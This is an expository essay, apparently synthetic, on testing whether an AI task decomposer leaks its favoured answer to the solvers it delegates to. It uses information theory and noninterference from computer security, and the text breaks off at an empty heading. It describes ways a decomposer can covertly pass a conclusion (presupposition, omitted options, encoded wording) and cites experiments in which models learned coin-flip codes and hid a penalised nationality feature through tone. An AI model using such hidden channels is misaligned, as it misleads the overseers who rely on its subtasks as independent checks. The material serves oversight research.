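# Testing whether a task decomposition gives the answer away to its solver

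## Splitting a question among models, and what a hidden answer would spoil

Question decomposition answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, answering those separately and combining the results. When language models do this, they fill three roles. A *decomposer* splits the question into subquestions. Each *solver* answers one subquestion, and its context contains neither the original question nor the other solvers' work. A *recomposer* gives the final answer based on the subquestions and their answers. One model can fill all three roles in separate runs. AI oversight researchers are interested in this method because it might let people check answers to questions they could not answer themselves.

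*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The question is "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" The decomposer split it into two questions about dates, one for each band. The solvers answered 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore, and the recomposer answered yes.

Many questions need more than one round. To find out whether the composer of *Fidelio* was older than Goethe, a decomposer must first ask who composed *Fidelio*, then ask when Beethoven was born. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' procedure, solvers first answer every subquestion that stands on its own. The decomposer then fills those answers into the remaining subquestions, drops or rewrites some, and repeats the process until it signals that it has enough information. So a subquestion can legitimately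 contain information that the decomposer has and the solver lacks, such as Beethoven's name, which the solver needs in order to give his birth date.

Now suppose the decomposer already favours the wrong answer to the question about the bands, namely that Paramore is the older one. It could still send out the same two neutral subquestions, or something like the second row here.

| | About The Shins | About Paramore |
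|---|---|---|
| Neutral split | When was the band The Shins formed? | When was the band Paramore formed? |
| Loaded split | The Shins came along a few years after Paramore. In what year did they form? | In what year did Paramore, the older of the two bands, form? |

A solver that reliably recalls 1996 will probably still give that date, but one that recalls it only weakly now has a hint and may answer 2006. The recomposer then receives 2006 and 2004, and answers no based on those two dates.

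### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

*Factored Cognition* is an early statement of the idea by Ought, a research organisation that looked for ways to use machine learning for deliberation. It describes a person with a computer and 15 minutes, which is enough time for many questions but not for one about an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are just as able, also have 15 minutes each, and reply at once. If every copy also has 100 assistants, these two layers bring the total to 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thought, more than a person puts in at a full-time job in a year. Ought uses the term factored cognition for mechanisms of this kind, which break sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks, so that no worker needs to know the big picture. The aim was partly to produce training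 data, because people who think in small, explicit steps leave a record that a machine can learn to imitate.

Some splits leave the decomposer little room to influence the answer. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker has to multiply 351 by 5,019 and can ask a helper for 300 times 5,019. That step follows from arithmetic, and the helper cannot tell from it what total the first worker expects. Most questions worth asking leave the decomposer more room. The same page describes two weaknesses of a tree of workers. If the worker at the top makes a mistake, the overall answer is wrong. The answer can also be wrong when every step looks reasonable to the worker who takes it, because no worker sees the whole computation. As one remedy, Ought suggests letting a worker call up the entire tree as data and set other workers to examine it, but grants that understanding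 a large computation in small pieces may be as hard as the original problem. Ought is concerned here with honest error, but workers who see only their own steps would also miss a decomposer that had settled the result in advance.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned delegation into a training method called iterated amplification. A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some way of telling good outputs from bad. For a task such as designing a transit system, people can neither demonstrate the right answer nor reliably judge one, but they may still be able to split the task up. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018) gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person can divide into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The method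 assumes that people can find such parts and can do the smallest pieces themselves, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

The training repeats two steps. In the first, a human expert H receives a question Q and asks subquestions one at a time, up to a fixed number k. A copy of the current model X answers each one, and H then writes an answer A to Q. The team of H and several copies of X is called the *amplified* system, written Amplify^H(X), and it should do somewhat better than X alone. In the second step, usually called *distillation*, X learns to predict A from Q without any helpers. The improved X then joins the next team, which can manage slightly harder questions, and the loop repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the loop more briefly as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering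 with access to M.

To save the human, H, from having to split every question, Christiano and colleagues trained another model, H′, to predict both the subquestions H would ask and the final answers H would give. H′ therefore both decomposes questions and recomposes the answers. They also expected that once X became very sophisticated, people might delegate the search for useful subquestions to it. A model that may well be able to guess the answer would then be splitting the question.

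Distillation makes this problem more serious because it keeps only the question and the final answer, (Q, A). If the decomposition gave the answer away, X still learns that answer, and nothing in the pair shows where it came from.

The 2018 experiments could not run into this problem because a hard-coded algorithm, with no favoured answer to pass on, did the splitting. They covered five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it took tens of thousands of example decompositions where ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. This is decent evidence that the training loop can work when the splits are sound, but the experiments did not test what happens when a capable model chooses them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which credits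 the 2018 work as an inspiration, breaks a complex task into a tree of local subtasks so that people without expertise can supervise it.

### How a tree of answers loses its value

A small answer is easier to check than a large one. For example, anyone can look up the year a band formed. A solver given only its own subquestion also cannot slant its answer towards a conclusion it has no information about.

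A loaded split removes the second of these protections. The solvers and their contexts are still separate, and the recomposer still follows the subanswers faithfully, so the tree looks like independent work even though the root fixed the result. A *hidden answer* is a conclusion that the decomposition carries to a solver in this way, beyond the help the solver is allowed.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues included this condition in their hypothesis. They expected separate contexts to weaken the influence of misleading material in the original question "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features". They also noted that the recomposer might ignore subanswers that did not fit its answer. A reader can detect that second problem because the final answer then does not follow from the subanswers. When an answer is hidden in a subquestion, the final answer does follow, so a reader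 who checks only the last step finds nothing wrong. In the loaded example, 2006 does come after 2004. Looking up the date would expose the error here, but people most want decomposition for questions whose parts are also laborious to check.

A conclusion hidden in the decomposition can do harm even when it is true. Suppose a decomposer guesses right on 80 per cent of some class of questions, and the solvers always follow its guess. The final answers are then also right 80 per cent of the time. The subanswers don't improve that accuracy, but they make every answer, including the wrong 20 per cent, look better supported than a bare guess. An overseer who wanted to know how far to trust the system would need to know whether the solvers could have reached a different answer.

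Decomposers are sometimes given the answer. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training models on mathematics, the decomposer's prompt contains both the problem and its correct final answer, along with instructions to write subproblems that build on one another. These subproblems serve as training material, and one rule requires the last to differ genuinely from the main problem. Training can also push a decomposer towards giving the answer away. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a supposed subquestion works through the whole problem and states the result.

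### How much current systems let the planner settle

Builders of AI agents now routinely split tasks, mostly to reduce cost and improve reliability. They tend to call the decomposer a planner and the solvers executors, and they differ widely on how much the planner should decide.

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that keeps the overall task from its executors. The stated purpose is to limit the scope of each job and keep the reasoning simple. The planner is instructed to write subtasks that another agent could complete without understanding the whole, and to avoid being too prescriptive about the steps. These instructions come close to the isolation that factored cognition calls for, but they also let the planner pass the user's original request to a subtask as an input, and tell it to explain briefly what each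 subtask achieves for the overall plan.

The planner also writes the tests that each executor's output must pass. Some are short Python programs, and the instructions call for checks on such things as whether a mathematical result is correct. An executor that fails can try again, up to three times by default, using the error message as a guide. If the planner has written the expected number into a test, the error message could reveal it to the executor.

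The accuracy figures are not enough to tell whether this happens. With the stronger GPT-4.1 as planner and the cheaper GPT-4o mini as executor, VeriMAP solved 41.2 per cent of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini alone solved 25.0 per cent, GPT-4.1 alone solved 40.8 per cent, and a team with a planner but no verification solved 21.4 per cent. The planner's tests may have caught real mistakes. In the one case that Xu and colleagues work through in detail, a check for leftover symbols in an expression exposes a wrong solution, and nothing in their account suggests that the check contained the right one. But the tests may also have steered GPT-4o mini towards results that GPT-4.1 had already reached, which would produce much the same score.

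Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, took the opposite approach. They compared teams of planners and executors, an arrangement they report is already in production in coding agents. They asked the planner for a "decision-complete plan" that leaves the executor "ZERO judgment calls". Every step has to name the exact tool, the exact arguments and what to do with the result, and the planner must also decide in advance what happens if a step fails. They wrote the prompt this way to stop executors from asking the user questions. A single executor then carries out the whole plan and writes the final answer.

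How much such a plan affects the score depends on the task. On a set of questions about medical records, a small model got 60.0 per cent right when it followed plans from a model of its own size, and 88.0 per cent when the plans came from a larger model of the same family. With the small planner and a larger executor, the score was only 62.0 per cent. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the questions, each of which depends on choosing the one correct place to request data from. A planner that names the exact request has already made that choice for the executor.

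This is fine as engineering, and nobody claims that these executors judge independently. It would be a problem if an overseer treated an executor's result as a second opinion on the planner's. The two systems look alike from the outside because both have a planner, instructions and a final answer. Their instructions are ordinary text that may contain anything from a neutral request to a finished conclusion.

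Computer security has a comparable problem with programs that must use a secret without revealing it. Two ideas from that field are noninterference, the property that changing a secret input changes nothing a given observer can see, and the covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. Here the secret would be the decomposer's conclusion, and the observer would be a solver. A decomposer has to tell its solvers something to be useful. Given that, can methods built on these ideas tell the neutral split about The Shins from the loaded one?

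## What counts as a hidden answer

The loaded split about The Shins and Paramore passes on a conclusion through words that are easy to identify. Other decompositions do so without any such words, so a test needs a definition that covers them too. The amount of information a decomposition holds about the true answer can't serve as that definition, because it is zero for every decomposition of a question with a fixed answer.

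### Four ways to pass on a conclusion

Suppose again that the decomposer wrongly concludes that Paramore is the older band. It can state this in a subquestion: "Paramore came first. In what year did The Shins form?" Stated conclusions are the easiest to catch, because a person or a text search can look for the answer in the subquestions.

A subquestion can also *presuppose* the conclusion by making sense only if the conclusion is true, as in "How many years after Paramore did The Shins form?" A solver that replies with a number has accepted that The Shins formed later.

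Models often accept such premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) put about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge to several models. They worded each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting it with citations. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims. Those figures average over all five wordings, including the neutral one, so some of the failures reflect ignorance. But the wording also had an effect, since agreement rose with the strength of the presupposition, and at the strongest level the models failed to challenge 37 to 70 per cent of the false claims. A demand for an article is not much like a subquestion, and the models date from 2025, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a current solver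 would do with a loaded date question.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57 per cent of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In most of those, it then made small errors while gathering supporting evidence and built on those errors. This fits the worry about a solver that only weakly recalls 1996.

A third way is to *leave out rival options*, as in "Did The Shins form in 2005, 2006 or 2007?" The subquestion doesn't mention Paramore, but every year listed is later than 2004, when Paramore formed. A solver can object that none of the years is right, but if it picks one, the recomposer will reach the decomposer's conclusion.

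Finally, the decomposer can *encode* its conclusion in the wording. It might write "When did The Shins form?" to signal yes and "In what year did The Shins form?" to signal no. Both are reasonable questions, and only a solver that shares the convention can extract the conclusion from the wording. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, trained models to use this kind of code when reasoning about coin flips, with "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails.

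A code does not have to be secret to work. In another of their experiments, a model summarised loan applications and then decided each one from its summary alone. In the data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted, and training penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one, which any careful reader could have noticed. Its decisions matched the data about 90 per cent of the time, whereas the proper rule about income and expenses would have matched 70 per cent. A decomposer could similarly reveal its answer through doubtful or confident phrasing, perhaps unintentionally.

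### Why Shannon information is always zero

Claude Shannon's information theory offers a natural way to put all four on one scale. Let X be the question, Y its true answer and Z the decomposition. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows X. The conditional mutual information

I(Z;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

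is then the further drop in uncertainty when that person also sees Z. It looks like exactly the right quantity, namely what the decomposition gives away about the answer beyond what the question gives away already.

But a mathematical question has only one right answer, so Y is a function of X. The same goes for a question about when two bands formed, if we treat the facts of the world as fixed. The rest takes two lines:

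1. Given X, only one value of Y is possible, so H(Y|X) = 0.
2. Extra knowledge cannot raise entropy on average, and entropy cannot be negative, so 0 ≤ H(Y|X,Z) ≤ H(Y|X) = 0, and hence I(Z;Y|X) = 0 − 0 = 0.

The proof uses no property of Z, so the result is zero for the neutral split, the loaded split, and even a decomposition that consists only of the correct answer.

Conditioning on X makes the measure zero for honest and leaky splits alike. Dropping X, on the grounds that the solver never sees it, gives I(Z;Y), which also fails to distinguish them because it is at its maximum for both. Take a set of questions about pairs of bands, half with the answer yes, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. The neutral split names both bands in the order of the original question. A reader who knew every date could work out the answer from the names and their order, so I(Z;Y) is already the full 1 bit, and adding a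 true hint cannot raise it.

The trouble is that Shannon's theory assumes a reader who can draw every consequence of what it knows without effort. Philosophers have long had the same problem with logic. If a valid argument's premises already contain its conclusion, it is hard to say how anyone learns anything by deduction. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", and D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, show that it follows directly from measuring a statement's information by the possibilities it rules out. A logical truth rules out none, so a valid inference adds no information. Abramsky (2014), in *Two Puzzles About Computation*, raises the same problem for computers, since we run a program to gain information even though its output follows from the program and its input. Multiplying 3 by 5 and factoring 15 connect the same numbers, but someone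 may need a computer for only one of these.

The result does not apply when the question does not determine the answer, as in a forecast, or when the decomposer has a document that settles it. In those cases H(Y|X) is above zero, so Shannon information can measure a leak. The result still covers hard questions with a fixed answer that nobody has yet worked out, which are a large part of what decomposition is for.

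### Taking the decomposer's conclusion as the secret

One repair is to let the secret be B, the decomposer's conclusion, instead of the true answer Y, since a hidden answer does harm even when it is true. B can differ from Y, and two runs on the same question can end with different conclusions. H(B|X) can therefore be above zero, and so can I(Z;B|X).

This works only if B varies for a given question. If the decomposer always reaches the same conclusion on that question, B is a function of X, and the two-line proof applies again with B in place of Y. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) points out more generally that if one variable is a copy of another, conditioning on the original reduces the measured information to zero, however strongly the copy influences what comes after it.

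In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) describe what amounts to two devices that copy the result of a coin toss and a display that copies the first device. Someone who has read the second device learns nothing more about the display by reading the first, so the conditional mutual information is 0 bits. But setting the first device by hand changes the display every time, and Ay and Polani count this as a flow of 1 bit. They compare intervening in this way to tracing a river's course with a dye, which must be something the water does not normally contain.

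For a decomposer, the equivalent of the dye is a conclusion that the tester assigns by tossing a coin, independently of the question. H(B|X) is then exactly 1 bit. Suppose the coin decides which band the decomposer takes to be older:

- If it sends the neutral split either way, I(Z;B|X) is 0.
- If it calls Paramore "the older of the two bands" whenever it believes so, and otherwise sends the neutral split, I(Z;B|X) is 1 bit, because even the absence of the phrase gives its belief away.
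- If it adds the phrase in only half of the runs in which it believes so, the phrase appears in a quarter of all runs and then leaves no doubt. In the other three quarters the odds are two to one that it favours The Shins, an uncertainty of 0.918 bits. So H(B|X,Z) = 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689, and I(Z;B|X) is about 0.31 bits.

The true dates play no part in these figures.

The drawback of this repair is that it measures what a decomposer does with a conclusion it was given. Ay and Polani caution that information flows do not add up the way water flows do, so disturbing a system does not directly measure the flow in the undisturbed system. A decomposer might pass on a conclusion from its instructions but leave out one it reached itself, or the reverse.

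### Measuring information for a limited reader

The other repair keeps Y as the target and gives up the all-powerful reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of prediction methods that a reader can actually use, for example everything a certain small model can learn to do. Each method f takes an input and returns probabilities for the possible answers. Their original definition compares a reader who has a message with one who has nothing. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended it to a reader who already has other information, and Anwar and colleagues use that conditional form for messages between models:

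I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z)

The terms are as follows:

- f[X](Y) is the probability that method f gives to the true answer after seeing the question.
- −log₂ f[X](Y) is the reader's surprise in bits. It is 0 if the reader was certain and right, and 1 if it gave the true answer a probability of one half.
- H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve from the question alone.
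- H_V(Y|X,Z) is the lowest average surprise when the reader also has the decomposition.

The set V must also let the reader ignore what it receives, so an extra message can never worsen the best average score. If V contains every possible function, H_V becomes Shannon's H and the result is zero again.

A small case shows the difference. Take 100 questions like the one about the bands, 50 with the answer yes and 50 with the answer no. The decomposer is right on 40 of each and hints at its conclusion in every split. The reader in this case cannot recall any dates, so from the question alone it can do no better than even odds, and H_V(Y|X) = 1 bit. With the splits in hand, its best policy is to give the hinted answer a probability of 0.8. Its average surprise is then

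0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits,

and the usable information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. For a reader who knows all the dates, both terms are 0 and so is the difference. The decompositions are the same in both cases.

The average doesn't show what happens on single questions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for individual cases, which can be negative when the reader would have done better to ignore the message. Here a correct hint scores 1 − 0.322 = 0.678 bits, while a wrong one scores 1 − 2.322 = −1.322 bits. A decomposer that passes on an error therefore gets a negative score in that case, even if its hints help on average.

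Computation can create usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory computation can't create information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. The encrypted text determines the original in principle, but it is almost useless to an ordinary reader until someone decrypts it. A decomposer that works out a hard answer and writes it into a subquestion similarly makes that answer usable to the solver.

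A decomposer that merely splits the question well also adds usable information about Y. If a reader is good at recalling one date but bad at comparing two bands in a single step, even the neutral split will improve its predictions. Usable information about Y therefore includes both leaks and legitimate help, so B is the better secret for a test meant to detect only leaks.

The tester can combine the two repairs by setting B with a coin toss and measuring how well a limited reader predicts it, which gives I_V(Z→B|X). A reader that can at least guess at even odds starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about B, as Shannon's ideal reader does, and can never end up with less uncertainty than the ideal reader. So I_V(Z→B|X) is at most I(Z;B|X). A limited reader may miss a leak, particularly an encoded one, but it cannot overestimate one, except through errors in estimating the averages from a finite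 sample.

### A subquestion that gives away the answer and still checks it

Both repairs measure what a decomposition carries. An old problem in number theory shows that this is only part of what matters. Pierre de Fermat looked at numbers of the form 2^(2^n) + 1, checked that they are prime for n from 0 to 4, and conjectured that they always are. As Conrad, in *Fermat Numbers and Their Factors*, recounts, Leonhard Euler refuted this with the next case, 2^32 + 1:

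4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417

Euler did not at first explain how he had found the factor. He later proved that any prime factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 64, so the first candidates are 193, 257, 449, 577 and 641.

Now let the question be "Is 2^32 + 1 prime?" and compare four ways to hand it out.

| What the solvers receive | Does it carry the decomposer's conclusion? | What settles the subanswers |
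|---|---|---|
| "Does p divide 4,294,967,297?", for every candidate p up to the square root | No | Division |
| "Does 641 divide 4,294,967,297?" | Yes, that the number is composite | Division |
| "4,294,967,297 is prime. What is the smallest number above 1 that divides it?" | Yes, that the number is prime | The premise, if the solver accepts it |
| "Does p divide 4,294,967,297?", for 193, 257, 449 and 577 only | Possibly, through what is missing | Division |

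The question about 641 gives away the decomposer's discovery. A decomposer that thought the original number was prime would have had no reason to single out 641, so a solver that cannot factor large numbers would do well to guess yes before doing any arithmetic. This is a bad leak on either measure, because the question carries a lot of usable information about Y and a lot of information about B.

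Yet the solver's division is a real check. It gives 6,700,417 with no remainder, regardless of what the decomposer believed. If the decomposer had wrongly settled on 577, the solver would have found a remainder of 288 and answered no. The tree would have been no closer to an answer, but the error would not have been carried into it. This assumes that the solver does the division and does not just guess from the unusual choice of number. If the solver is also asked for the quotient, the recomposer can easily check it by multiplying it back.

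A decomposer could avoid the leak by sending out the whole list of candidates, but there are roughly 200 of them below the square root. With the leak, the solver needs only one division. This shortcut works only when the number is composite, since one factor is enough to prove that, whereas proving a number prime by division requires testing every candidate.

In the third row, the decomposer passes on Fermat's mistaken premise that 4,294,967,297 is prime. A solver that trusts this premise can answer, without dividing anything, that the number's smallest divisor above 1 is the number itself. The recomposer then concludes from this subanswer that the number is prime, although the subanswer only restates the decomposer's premise.

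Whether a solver accepts a false premise depends on the model. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) gave models competition problems altered to make the statements false. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29 per cent of the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models to try to prove claims that recent research papers had refuted. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did. The two tests use different problems, and a request to *try* to prove something leaves more room for refusal than a subquestion that asserts its premise as a fact. Still, the best models have become much harder to mislead in mathematics, where a solver can often check the premise for itself. A solver asked to judge a historical source or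 a business plan usually has no comparable way to check.

In the fourth row, every solver correctly answers no. A recomposer that takes the four candidates for a complete list will conclude that the number is prime. The decomposer stopped one candidate too early, either by accident or because it had already decided on the answer. This is not strictly a hidden answer, since the omission doesn't change any solver's reply, but the final answer is just as wrong. A test that measures only the influence on solvers would miss this error.

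Carrying information and replacing the solver's work are therefore different faults. The 641 question only carries information, while the question built on Fermat's belief does both. The two faults also need different tests. A tester can check whether a decomposition carries a conclusion by comparing the decompositions a model writes under different conclusions. Checking whether the conclusion has replaced the solver's work requires looking at the subanswers in a case where the correct subanswer stays the same. For example, the Shins formed in 1996 whichever band the decomposer thinks is older, so if the solver's date changes with the decomposer's opinion, the solver is no longer contributing its own evidence.

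### Does every good decomposition give something away?

One objection is that useful subquestions come from people who have some idea of the answer. A doctor who suspects a disease orders the tests that would confirm it, and Euler's question about 641 was worth asking because he knew what the division would show. If decomposers could reveal nothing they know about the answer, they could only split tasks blindly or exhaustively, and decomposition would lose most of its value.

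The objection is right about knowledge in general, but knowing how to settle a question is different from having a belief about the answer. Euler's theorem about multiples of 64 is knowledge of the first kind. It greatly shortens the list of candidates, and a decomposer could use it in the same way whether it expected the number to be prime or composite. If B is the secret, the measure doesn't penalize this help, because the decomposition stays the same when B changes. A measure based on Y would penalize it, which is a good reason to prefer B.

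The objection still holds for 641 itself and for the doctor's choice of test. In both cases the decomposition depends on the favoured conclusion and is better for it. No measure of information can distinguish this kind of help from a harmful hint of the same size, because they differ in what the solver still has to do. The definition of a hidden answer therefore refers to influence *beyond permitted help*, and somebody has to decide what to permit before a test can find a violation. Under the strictest rule, which permits no help of this kind, a change in the decomposer's conclusion must not change anything that a solver sees.

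## Noninterference applied to a decomposition

In computer security, this strict rule is called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for computers that several groups of users share. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Formally, they treat the computer as a machine that is always in some state. Each command from a user can move it to a new state, and what a user sees depends on the state. Let w be any sequence of commands, and let w∖G be the same sequence without the commands from users in group G. Then G does not interfere with a group G′ if

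out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′, where out(w, u) is what u sees after w. Suppose, for example, that the commands for creating, changing and deleting a file do not interfere with some user. If the file did not exist at the start, that user must always get the reply that it does not exist, even after someone else has created it.

Later authors mostly talk about *high* (secret) and *low* (public) inputs instead of users and commands. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) requires that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. If P(l, h) is the program's low output on low input l and high input h, this means that P(l, h) = P(l, h′) for all l, h and h′.

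### A leak through a branch

A program can break this rule without ever copying the secret. In these three lines, *high* is a secret bit and an observer sees the final value of *low*:

```
low = 0
if high == 1:
    low = 1
```

The observer can determine the secret exactly, although both assignments to *low* use constants. When *high* is 0, the third line doesn't run, and the observer learns the secret from the missing assignment. Similarly, in the coin-toss example, the absence of the phrase "the older of the two bands" revealed a decomposer's belief.

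This kind of leak is easy to miss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found it in CaMeL, a system that protects AI agents from malicious text in the data they read. When a secret decides which branch a program takes, CaMeL marks the variables changed on that branch as secret, but not those that the other branch would have changed. Garby and colleagues wrote a short program that tests whether a customer's balance is above a threshold. Because the program skips one assignment, it ends with a variable that equals the result of the test. CaMeL still treats this variable as public, so it lets the program send an email that depends on it.

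### Systems with random outputs

A language model samples its output, so two runs with identical inputs can differ. The probabilistic form of noninterference therefore compares distributions. For every low output o, it requires

P(o | l, h) = P(o | l, h′).

A system can leak a secret even when the same outputs are possible for every value of the secret. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. Both outputs are possible whatever h is. But if the system picks each of its three options a third of the time, it outputs 0 in two thirds of runs when h is 0 and in one third when h is 1. An observer who watches enough runs with the same h will be able to infer its value.

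Clarkson and Schneider use this system to show that a system can lose the property when someone narrows its choices. A version that always outputs h does nothing the original could not do, yet it reveals the secret completely. Decomposers could have a similar problem. Suppose one starts a subquestion with "When" 51 per cent of the time if it favours The Shins as the older band and 49 per cent of the time if it favours Paramore. This leaks very little while the model samples at random. But if an operator sets the model to always choose the most probable wording, "When" appears every time under one conclusion and never under the other. A test result therefore applies only to the sampling settings the tester used.

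### Comparing runs

Some security rules apply to each run separately. For example, a program that must not write to the network after reading a file breaks that rule if it does so in even one run. But under noninterference, whether a run is acceptable depends on what the system does in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such a property of a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example, since whether one slow run breaks the limit depends on the other runs.

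This means that nobody can find a violation by reading a single decomposition. For example, a decomposer might write the subquestion "The Shins came along a few years after Paramore. In what year did they form?" If it writes this only when it believes that Paramore is older, it breaks the rule. If it writes this whatever it has concluded, perhaps because the user's question contained that sentence, it doesn't break the rule, although the solver still receives a false premise. The neutral split can also be part of a leak, if the decomposer uses it only when it favours The Shins.

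For ordinary programs, *self-composition* turns the comparison into a check on a single program. The method is to write the program twice in a row, with new names for all the variables in the second copy:

```
low = 0
if high == 1:
    low = 1
low2 = 0
if high2 == 1:
    low2 = 1
```

One run of this longer program simulates two runs of the original. The test checks whether *low* and *low2*, if they start equal, also end equal for every pair of secrets. Here they don't, because setting *high* to 0 and *high2* to 1 leaves *low* at 0 and *low2* at 1. Clarkson and Schneider call properties that a pair of runs can refute *2-safety* properties, and they extend the method to properties that take k runs to refute.

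A single pair of runs is not enough to show a violation in a random system, because two decompositions will often differ even when the decomposer's conclusion is the same. Clarkson and Schneider show that a violation of probabilistic noninterference consists of a set of runs large enough to determine the probability of some output. A decomposer can write so many different texts that a tester would normally have to estimate the probabilities from samples.

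A tester with full access to a language model can check for a violation without sampling. The tester calculates the probability the model gives to a particular text after a prompt with one conclusion, then after a prompt with the other. If the two probabilities differ, the model violates noninterference. This works only if the model writes its decomposition without reasoning first. Otherwise, it could reach the same text through a vast number of chains of reasoning, and the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

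Proving the property from the code around the model is even harder. *PACE* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, points out that self-composition needs an adequate model of both runs, and that an agent's code may not capture how the agent will choose its inputs. The paper uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim to achieve it.

### The text and the answers

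In a decomposition, the question q is the low input, the decomposer's conclusion b is the high input, and the solver is the observer. "Low" here means that the question may influence what the solver sees, since the solver never reads the question itself. Let z be everything the decomposer sends, including the order, number and routing of the subquestions, and let a be the solvers' answers taken together. There are then two properties to test:

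- **Text-level noninterference:** P(z | q, b) = P(z | q, b′) for every question, every decomposition and every pair of conclusions.
- **Outcome-level noninterference:** P(a | q, b) = P(a | q, b′) for every question, every set of answers and every pair of conclusions.

Neither allows for permitted help. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, adapts noninterference with a function that specifies the allowed leakage. A decomposition would need a similar exception, known as declassification.

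The text-level property implies the outcome-level one if the solvers see nothing except z. In that case, once z is fixed, their answers no longer depend on b, so

P(a | q, b) = Σ P(a | z) × P(z | q, b),

where the sum runs over all possible decompositions z. Only the last factor contains b, and text-level noninterference makes it the same for every b. The sum is then the same too.

The argument also covers decomposers that work in rounds, provided the condition holds in each round. Given the same question and exchange so far, the next batch of subquestions must have the same distribution for every b. Multiplying the probabilities across rounds then shows that the whole exchange has the same distribution for every b.

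The condition that solvers see nothing else is easy to break. In VeriMAP, for example, error messages from the planner's tests could reveal the planner's conclusion to an executor even if the subtasks did not. The tests and their messages therefore have to count as part of z.

When an imperfect decomposer's belief affects its text, the solver's answers can differ between beliefs by at most as much as the texts do. The usual measure of this difference is the statistical distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose the decomposer adds its phrase about Paramore in half of the runs in which it believes Paramore is older, and never otherwise. The distance between the two distributions of texts is then 0.5. Suppose a solver dates The Shins to 1996 in 90 per cent of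 runs with the neutral split and in 60 per cent with the split that contains the phrase, and otherwise says 2006. When the decomposer believes Paramore is older, the solver answers 1996 in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent under the opposite belief. The distance between the answers is therefore 0.15, and no solver could make it larger than 0.5.

The converse fails, because a solver can ignore a difference in the text:

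| What the decomposer does | The solver | Text level | Outcome level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the neutral split under either conclusion | Any | Holds | Holds |
| Calls Paramore older when it believes so | Recalls both dates firmly | Fails | Holds |
| Calls Paramore older when it believes so | Recalls the dates weakly and follows the hint | Fails | Fails |
| Writes "When did" for yes and "In what year" for no | Does not know the code | Fails | Holds |
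| Writes "When did" for yes and "In what year" for no | Knows the code and follows it | Fails | Fails |

The outcome-level property is thus a property of the decomposer and solver together, so it can hold with one solver and fail with another even when the decomposer stays the same. A solver that is a copy of the decomposer seems more likely than a different model to share its codes, and such copies are common where one model fills every role.

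The text-level property, by contrast, holds exactly when the outcome-level property holds for every possible solver. If some text is more probable under one conclusion than another, a solver that answers 1 to exactly that text and 0 to anything else will have different answer distributions under the two conclusions. Someone who expects to replace the solver later would therefore do better to test the text.

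But the text-level property also rules out useful help, such as the question about 641. The outcome-level property can wrongly fail on that question too, because dividing correctly gives yes for 641 and no for 577. A tester should therefore apply the outcome-level property only to subquestions whose correct answer is the same under either conclusion, such as the year The Shins formed.

### What labels can guarantee

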